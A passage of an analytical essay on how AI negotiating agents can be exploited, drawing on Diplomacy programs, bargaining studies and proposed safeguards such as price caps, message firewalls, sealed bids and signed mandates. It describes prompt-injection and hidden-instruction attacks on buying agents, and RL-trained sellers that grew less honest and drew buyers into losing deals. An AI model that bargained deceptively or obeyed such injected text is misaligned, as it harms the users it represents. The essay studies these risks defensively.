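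DORA could still do well against weaker opponents. It scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). But SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

DORA did badly in the seven-player game because the other players had learned to play differently. None of them was trying to exploit it, whereas the ring attack was a deliberate exploit. A bargaining program trained only against itself could fail with ordinary customers for the same reason as DORA, for example by treating a normal opening offer as a refusal to deal. Language models have an advantage here because they learn human conventions from text, but we can't infer from this how they would do against someone who uses those conventions to mislead them.

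### Staying close to human play

A later program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play but lost points for straying too far from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate people. Let *τ* be the imitator's strategy, *π* the strategy under consideration and *u*(*π*) its expected score. The program tries to maximise

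*u*(*π*) − *λD*(*π*, *τ*),

where *D* measures how far *π* is from *τ*, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The best strategy under this rule chooses each action *a* with a probability proportional to *τ*(*a*) × *e*<sup>*Q*(*a*)/*λ*</sup>, where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected score.

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. If *λ* is 0.1, the ratio of B's probability to A's is (0.1/0.9) × *e*, or about 0.30, so the program chooses B 23% of the time. If *λ* is 0.01, it chooses B more than 99.9% of the time. Raising *λ* therefore makes the program play more like people and choose the better move less often.

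Diplodocus models the other players as having values of *λ* from 0.0001 to 0.1, and normally uses the smallest value for its own moves. Its training therefore prepares it for players ranging from those who mostly follow human habits to those who mostly pursue points, rather than for copies of itself.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. They averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. A program trained only to beat the human imitator averaged 23% and ranked sixth. The margins of error are too wide to establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but the gap between it and DORA is large. Human data made self-play much better preparation for playing with people. The tournament didn't measure how much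 an opponent trained against Diplodocus could win.

Cicero uses this approach in the version of Diplomacy with private messages, which is closer to bargaining. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*) trained its language model on about 12.9 million messages from human games. A separate planning program, trained by self-play with a penalty for unusual play, first chooses moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. It picks moves that the other player is likely to accept and that help Cicero most. The language model then writes a message that fits the plan, and filters remove messages that make no sense or would reveal too much.

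Cicero predicts what other players will do by considering both the messages and what each player would gain by breaking its word. The researchers didn't rely on imitation because a model can learn misleading links between what people write and what they do next. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts that England will retreat and starts moving its own armies away. If England instead asks for two positions that protect France to be given up, Cicero pulls back a fleet but keeps its armies in place. An AI negotiator could check a price offer similarly by considering what the other side would gain from lying.

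Over 40 online games, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. The opponents didn't know they were playing with an AI, so they had no reason to look for its particular weaknesses.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, told players in advance that some opponents would be Cicero. Cicero won 20 of 24 games, but this overstates its advantage, because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. People lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

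Cicero was hard to persuade. People who suggested a move that the other player hadn't planned succeeded 21.1% of the time with another person, but only 8.6% of the time with Cicero. This could be a sign of robustness, or of Cicero ignoring good advice. When copies of Cicero played each other, exchanging messages made little difference to the results, so its planning probably mattered much more than its conversation. A language model that negotiates without a separate planner may be easier to persuade.

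### Training a bargainer for profit

The third stage, reinforcement learning on deals, can bring back the narrow range of opponents of self-play. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied this with buyers and sellers of cheap groceries. In each round, both sides simultaneously send a message and a price. If the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Each side can also trade elsewhere at its own limit, so neither has any reason to accept a worse price.

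The researchers first tested five models without extra training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In some games, only one agent knew the other's limit. GPT-5.2 then rated the conversations for how honest the informed agent was and how readily the uninformed agent believed it. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means judging claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them, the uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 for trust. The informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, where 1 means making misleading claims without quite lying.

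These slightly gullible agents, the uninformed buyers and sellers, still got between 58% and 70% of the surplus, although in theory the informed side should do better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side set an extreme opening price and the informed side moved towards it. A buyer who believes a false claim loses nothing if they still offer a low price. The informed agents seem to have the more serious problem, because they knew how far the other side could go and still gave up most of the surplus.

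The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning switched off. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. In one set of experiments, they trained only the buyer or only the seller, against an untrained copy of the model. They used two learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they restrict the changes from each round of training. The table shows the results when only the trained agent knew both limits.

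| Trained agent | Price change in its favour, as a share of the surplus | Change in its honesty rating |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 45% | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 46% | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 35% | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 47% | −0.72 |

The reward had no term for honesty, but all four agents became less honest as they became better at getting a good price. The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The buyer's average share of the surplus fell from 63% before the training to a loss of about 3% afterwards, even though the buyer could have walked away and bought the item elsewhere at its limit.

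This is a clear case of an agent learning to draw its opponent into losing deals. It resembles the attack on KataGo, since the seller practised against one fixed victim. But the victim was a small model without reasoning, so we can't infer from this result whether the same training would work against a leading negotiator. The seller's aggression also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 28 percentage points.

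In the other experiments, one model learned to play both roles against itself. In most conditions, prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. When only the buyer knew both limits, the two sides' total gain fell from 90% of the available surplus to 83%. The largest loss from self-play is 14 percentage points in the paper's main text but 8 in its appendix, where the 14-point loss is for games between a trained seller and an untrained buyer.

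Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't test why this happened. Part of the reason may be that many different splits can be equilibria, so nothing in self-play pushes the model towards an even one. Once the model asks for more as a seller, it does better as a buyer by giving in than by losing the deal. The seller can also profit from a strategy that wastes some of the surplus. For example, it might go from getting 50% of the surplus in every negotiation to getting 65% in 85% of them and reaching no deal in the rest. Its average share would rise to about 55%, the buyer's would fall from 50% to about 30%, and the other 15% would be lost.

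Self-play also failed to teach the buyer to protect itself. In one example, a buyer could pay up to $6.17 for a bag of salt. The untrained model bought it for $5.84. After self-play, the model bought it from a copy of itself for $6.50, which exceeded the limit and so earned a negative reward. Both sides' messages were as bland as before, so someone reading only the words might not have noticed anything wrong.

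### Training against many opponents

One remedy is population training, in which a program practises against a varied group of opponents. A league is a more elaborate form that keeps old versions of the program as opponents, so that it doesn't forget how to beat them, and adds exploiters trained to find its current weaknesses. DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. A league for bargaining could include sellers who never lower their price, sellers who lie or beg, and opponents trained to exploit the program, as KataGo's adversary was.

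This takes a lot of computation. Each of the main training runs for the grocery experiments used eight graphics processors for up to 24 hours, or up to 192 processor-hours, to train one small model. Training twenty specialised opponents of the same size would take up to 3,840 processor-hours, not counting the main program's own training against them. The opponents would also need more training whenever the main program changed. Leading models are much larger and would need correspondingly more computation.

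Developers also have to decide how common each type of opponent should be in training. If half the sellers in training are swindlers, a buyer does well to distrust everyone, but it would then walk away from many good deals in a market where only one seller in a hundred is a swindler. If training includes too few swindlers, the buyer may not learn to deal with them.

A large group of training opponents can be less varied than it seems. Tseng and colleagues tried a nine-round defence in which each adversary continued from the previous one and attacked with rings, and the network still lost to new forms of the ring attack. A league of AI negotiators that all start from one language model might likewise share a blind spot that none of them discovers.

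### One model, many users

If thousands of people use the same model to negotiate, somebody who finds a weakness in one person's agent can try it on all the others. Giving the agents different instructions and price limits doesn't necessarily protect them. The agents in the MIT competition shared one model but had different instructions, and prompt injection still worked on them.

An attacker who has practised on a copy of the model still has to recognise it in a real negotiation. In the Diplomacy games, people who had already played with Cicero were better at identifying it among their opponents. Companies may make this easier by announcing which model their agents use.

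An exploit does less damage when negotiators run on different models. The hidden instructions that worked on GPT-4o in Microsoft's simulated market didn't work on Claude Sonnet 4. But different models can still share a weakness, as the Go programs did with the ring, especially if their developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

One advantage of sharing a model is that a developer who learns of an attack can repair the model for everyone at once. But the developer may be slow to learn of an attack, because a user who pays a little too much may never report the loss. The employees in Anthropic's market didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent.

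## What a negotiator can say and do, and what an exploit costs

A Go board has 361 points, so KataGo's adversary had at most 362 moves to choose from on any turn, including passing. A counterpart that negotiates in free text has far more options, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> sequences of 100 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but nobody could test a negotiator against more than a tiny share of the sensible ones.

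The effects a message can have matter more than the number of possible messages. KataGo sees the whole board, and the rules fix the effect of every move, so its opponent has nothing to lie about. A bicycle seller can falsely claim that a cracked frame is sound, that another buyer is on the way, or that the agent's user has already approved a higher price. The seller can also use prompt injection to change the agent's goal, which no Go position can do to KataGo.

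Free text therefore gives an opponent more ways to attack, but taking it away doesn't make a system safe. The ring attack uses only legal Go moves, and a seller who could send only prices could still exploit a buyer that always moves halfway towards the seller's last price.

### Ways out of a bad position

A Go program that detects a possible trap can only keep playing or resign, and resigning loses the game. A negotiator has more choices. If the seller claims that somebody else will pay $950 tonight, the buyer's agent can ask for proof, consult its user, wait until tomorrow, contact another seller or walk away. Walking away costs the two sides together at most $400, the difference between the seller's limit of $600 and the buyer's limit of $1,000. It costs the buyer very little if a shop sells the same bicycle for almost the same price.

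These choices help only if the agent uses them. For more than a hundred moves, KataGo could have saved its ring but didn't. Liu and colleagues let their buyers quit at any turn, but found that existing models often accepted a bad offer within the first few turns, revealed their price limit, or exceeded it to get a deal. However, an agent that checks every claim and consults its user about every offer saves the user little work and may lose good deals to faster buyers.

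### Separating talk from binding offers

Developers can limit the damage from a bad conversation by separating the messages from the part of the system that makes commitments. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each reply contains private reasoning, a message to the other side and one action. The action must be an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, an acceptance, a rejection or a decision to quit. A buyer that writes "I might manage $950" hasn't committed to that price unless its action also offers it.

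The buyer in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) also must make its offers in a fixed format, and its instructions forbid it from accepting a price above its limit. But Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that buyers sometimes exceeded budgets they had been told to respect, and sometimes offered more than the retail price. Ordinary code can block any action with a price above $1,000 before it takes effect, whatever the other side has written.

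A stricter design takes prices away from the language model altogether. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, built one for freight brokers, who hire carriers to move goods. If *r* is the lowest rate the broker might pay, *g* is its target and the talks last at most *T* rounds, the broker's offer in round *t* is

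*r* + (*t*/*T*)<sup>1/*β*</sup>(*g* − *r*).

Suppose *r* is $1,800, *g* is $2,100 and there are ten rounds. If *β* is 1, the offer rises by $30 each round and reaches $1,950 in the fifth. If *β* is 0.4, the offer is only $1,853 in the fifth round. The program concedes slowly when the gap between *r* and *g* is wide and quickly when it is narrow. A language model may put the offers into words, but it doesn't choose the numbers.

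The researchers compared this formula with GPT-OSS-20b, a small model that set its own prices, in simulated talks with five types of scripted carrier. In completed deals, the formula saved 69.0% of the range between the broker's lowest and highest acceptable rates, and the model saved 64.2%. The formula made a deal in 64.4% of cases and the model in 69.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. When failed talks are counted as zero savings, both saved about 44% or 45%, so having the formula set prices instead of this model cost the broker almost nothing.

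The carrier's messages never reach the formula, so hidden instructions in them can't change its prices. This follows from the design, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test it with an attacker. The formula's offers also rise on schedule whatever the carrier does, so a carrier who knows the schedule can wait for the $2,100 in round ten. The broker's savings were 65.9% with carriers that barely moved until after round seven, compared with 81.1% with cooperative carriers.

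### Filtering the other side's messages

A negotiator sometimes needs to know more than a price. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that lets through only the information a task requires. A language model converts each incoming message into a fixed list of fields, such as a hotel's star rating and price per night. Ordinary code then deletes anything that doesn't fit those fields. Names become labels like "hotel_3", because a name could contain a hidden instruction. The filter also removes a warning that the last room is about to be booked, because there is no field for it. A second filter makes the user's personal data less specific before the agent sees it.

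The researchers tested both filters with 864 attacks on agents that were planning trips, looking for homes or buying insurance. With GPT-5 as the agent, the filters reduced the success rate of manipulation attempts from 60.4% to 3.4%, and that of attempts to extract private information from 84.7% to 10.2%. The agents generally did their tasks about as well as before. In the travel tasks, converting the messages by itself reduced the success rate of manipulation attempts on GPT-5 from 55.3% to 1.1%.

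An agent that resists manipulation may still leak private information. Without the filters, Claude Sonnet 4 fell for only 4% of the manipulation attempts in the travel tasks, but 56% of the attempts to get private information from it succeeded. In haggling, the most valuable private information is the price limit.

This is the best evidence that a safeguard can block manipulative text, but the tasks didn't involve haggling over a price. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, whereas the repaired Go programs lost to adversaries trained against them. The code checks the form of a claim but not whether it is true, so a two-star hotel can still enter five stars. The second filter would need different rules for haggling. In the travel tasks, it lets the agent see the user's budget as a range, which is sensible when planning a trip. But a bicycle seller who learns that the buyer can pay "between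 $900 and $1,000" knows almost as much as one who learns the exact limit.

### Sealed bids

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a neutral program that sets the price from sealed bids that neither side's language model chooses. If the buyer's private maximum is at least as high as the seller's private minimum, the price is halfway between them. If the seller's list price is lower than the buyer's maximum, the program uses the list price instead of the maximum. The user must approve the offer before any money moves.

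For the bicycle, which has a list price of $1,050, the program averages the buyer's maximum of $1,000 and the seller's minimum of $600 to set a price of $800. Begging and false deadlines can't change that price, but false bids can. A buyer who reports a maximum of $800 pays $700, and a seller who reports a minimum of $900 gets $950. If both do this, the program finds no deal, and they lose the $400 surplus.

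The price also reveals the other side's bid. After selling for $800, a seller who honestly reported a minimum of $600 can work out that the buyer's maximum was 2 × 800 − 600 = $1,000. If the same buyer returns with the same maximum, the seller can report a minimum of $998 and get $999. Cognizant acknowledges both problems, and its demonstration doesn't test the system against people who try to cheat.

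### What an enforced limit saves

Suppose 90 of every 100 bicycle sellers bargain normally and sell for $800, while the other 10 know a trick that makes the buyer's agent ignore its instructions and pay $1,500. The user gains $200 from a normal purchase and loses $500 when a seller uses the trick. The average gain per purchase is 0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $500 = $130.

Suppose code blocks any price above $1,000. The ten sellers use the same trick to get $999, which leaves the user $1 better off. The average gain rises to 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 1 = $180.10, compared with $200 if nobody used the trick. The limit prevents most of the damage, and it matters more as the trick spreads. If half the sellers used it, the user would on average gain $100.50 with the limit and lose $150 without it. But a seller still has a reason to use the trick, which raises the seller's profit from $200 to $399.

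The table shows which mistakes the limit stops.

| What the agent does | User's result without the limit | User's result with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $1,500 | Loses $500 | No deal |
| Pays $999 when $700 was available | Gains $1 instead of $300 | The same |
| Reveals the $1,000 limit, so the seller holds out for $990 | Gains $10 | The same |
| Pays $900 and accepts a useless repair plan at $20 a month for two years | Loses $380 | The same |

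The repair plan makes this a losing deal even though the price is below the limit. Better code could add up all the payments, but it couldn't account for losing the right to return the bicycle unless the user had put a value on that right. Cognizant's formula also leaves out such terms, including quality, timing and cancellation.

Asking the user to approve the purchase would probably catch the repair plan. It is less likely to catch the $999 price, because the user can see that the price is within the limit but not that the seller would have taken $700.

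Hiding the true limit from the model might help more. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products. A user could give the model a limit of $850 and have the code ask for approval of any price between $850 and $1,000. The model can't reveal the higher figure because it was never given it. A seller who discovers the $850 limit can hold out for that price, but the user still pays $150 less than the true limit.

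### Signed mandates

A company that takes a payment can't know what limits the user set unless somebody tells it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) passes on these limits in signed records called mandates (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Mandate*). If the user is present, the shop signs the final order, and the user sees it and approves one mandate for the order and another for the payment. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the order, so neither can be used for a different one.

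A version released in April 2026 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The user signs a mandate with limits in advance, and the agent later signs one for each purchase. The shop and the payment companies have to check that each purchase is within the limits. They also have to keep track of any total budget, because an agent with a limit of $1,000 per purchase could otherwise be talked into making several purchases that together exceed the budget.

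These checks would block a payment of $1,500 but not one of $999. Aviv and colleagues built a test system and found that a purchase can have valid signatures and still not be what the user wanted, if somebody has manipulated the information the agent relied on. The mandate protects the terms from changes after signing, but most of the exploits researchers have tried on negotiators happen before signing.

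Anthropic has considered a signed document for negotiations too, according to accounts of an October 2026 report in the Financial Times. NDTV Profit says the document would verify the user's instructions, the user's goals and the rules the agent must follow. Clubic compares it to a mandate in French law, which limits a representative to the authority the client has given. Anthropic is also consulting law firms about how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, and is considering when an agent should go back to its user. The company declined to comment, and none of these accounts mentions a test of the document.

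The Italian site TecnoAndroid suggests that agents could check each other's documents. A buyer's agent could then prove that it has no authority to pay more than $800, which would make its commitment credible. But a seller who sees a document with a limit of $1,000 knows exactly how much to ask for. AP2 reduces this risk by keeping the payment limits in a separate mandate that goes to the payment companies and not to the shop.

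A signature is also of little use if the agent has misunderstood what its user wants. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account, the researchers behind Anthropic's September report on its book-trading experiment note that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that human brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

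### When a bargaining error is expensive

A single blunder can lose a game of Go, so the adversary's win rate is a good measure of the damage it does. In bargaining, an exploit that usually succeeds may still do little damage. A trick that adds $20 to the price in 97% of negotiations earns a seller $19.40 on average, while one that adds $500 in 5% of them earns $25.

The sums in experiments have mostly been small. According to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*, agents in Anthropic's first market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, an average of about $22 each. Even a terrible deal at that price would lose little money.

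Small errors add up when a company repeats them. If a purchasing agent places 50,000 orders a year at $200 each and pays 3% too much, the company loses $300,000, though no single order looks suspicious. Errors are also expensive when a contract is hard to leave. Suppose a buyer overpays by $500 for a bicycle but can return it for a $30 fee. If they notice in time, they lose only $30. A company that signs a three-year contract at $500 a month too much loses $18,000.

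Threats can cause losses that a price limit doesn't prevent. Suppose a shop earns $2,000 a month from an existing supply contract, and the supplier threatens to stop deliveries for a month unless the shop's agent pays an extra $1,500. If code blocks the payment and the supplier carries out the threat, the shop loses $2,000. If the code allows the payment, the shop loses $1,500 and the supplier learns that threats work. The shop needs some other protection, such as a second supplier or a contract that a court will enforce.

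### How much practice an attacker gets

The researchers who attacked KataGo could query a frozen copy as often as they liked. An attacker who has to practise on a company's working negotiator has a much harder task. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned from about 31,000 negotiations. At 20 negotiations a day, that would take more than four years, and the company would probably have changed its model by then. The attacker may also lose a deal with every failed attempt, and the company can block an account that keeps sending strange messages.

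This protection is weaker for personal agents that anyone can use. Meta's Muse, for example, is free up to a usage limit, according to Clubic. A dishonest seller could tell it to buy an imaginary bicycle and practise selling to it, which the provider might mistake for ordinary use. Other attacks, such as the hidden instructions in Microsoft's simulated market, need hardly any practice. Once somebody publishes a trick that works, others can copy it.

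An enforced limit makes a long search for an exploit less profitable. Suppose finding a trick costs $50,000, and the trick raises the price of a bicycle from $800 to $1,500. The seller earns an extra $700 per sale and recovers the cost after 72 sales. If code caps the price at $999, the extra profit falls to $199 and recovering the cost takes 252 sales. A single private seller could not make even 72 sales, but a large dealer could make 252 within months if many of its customers used the same agent.
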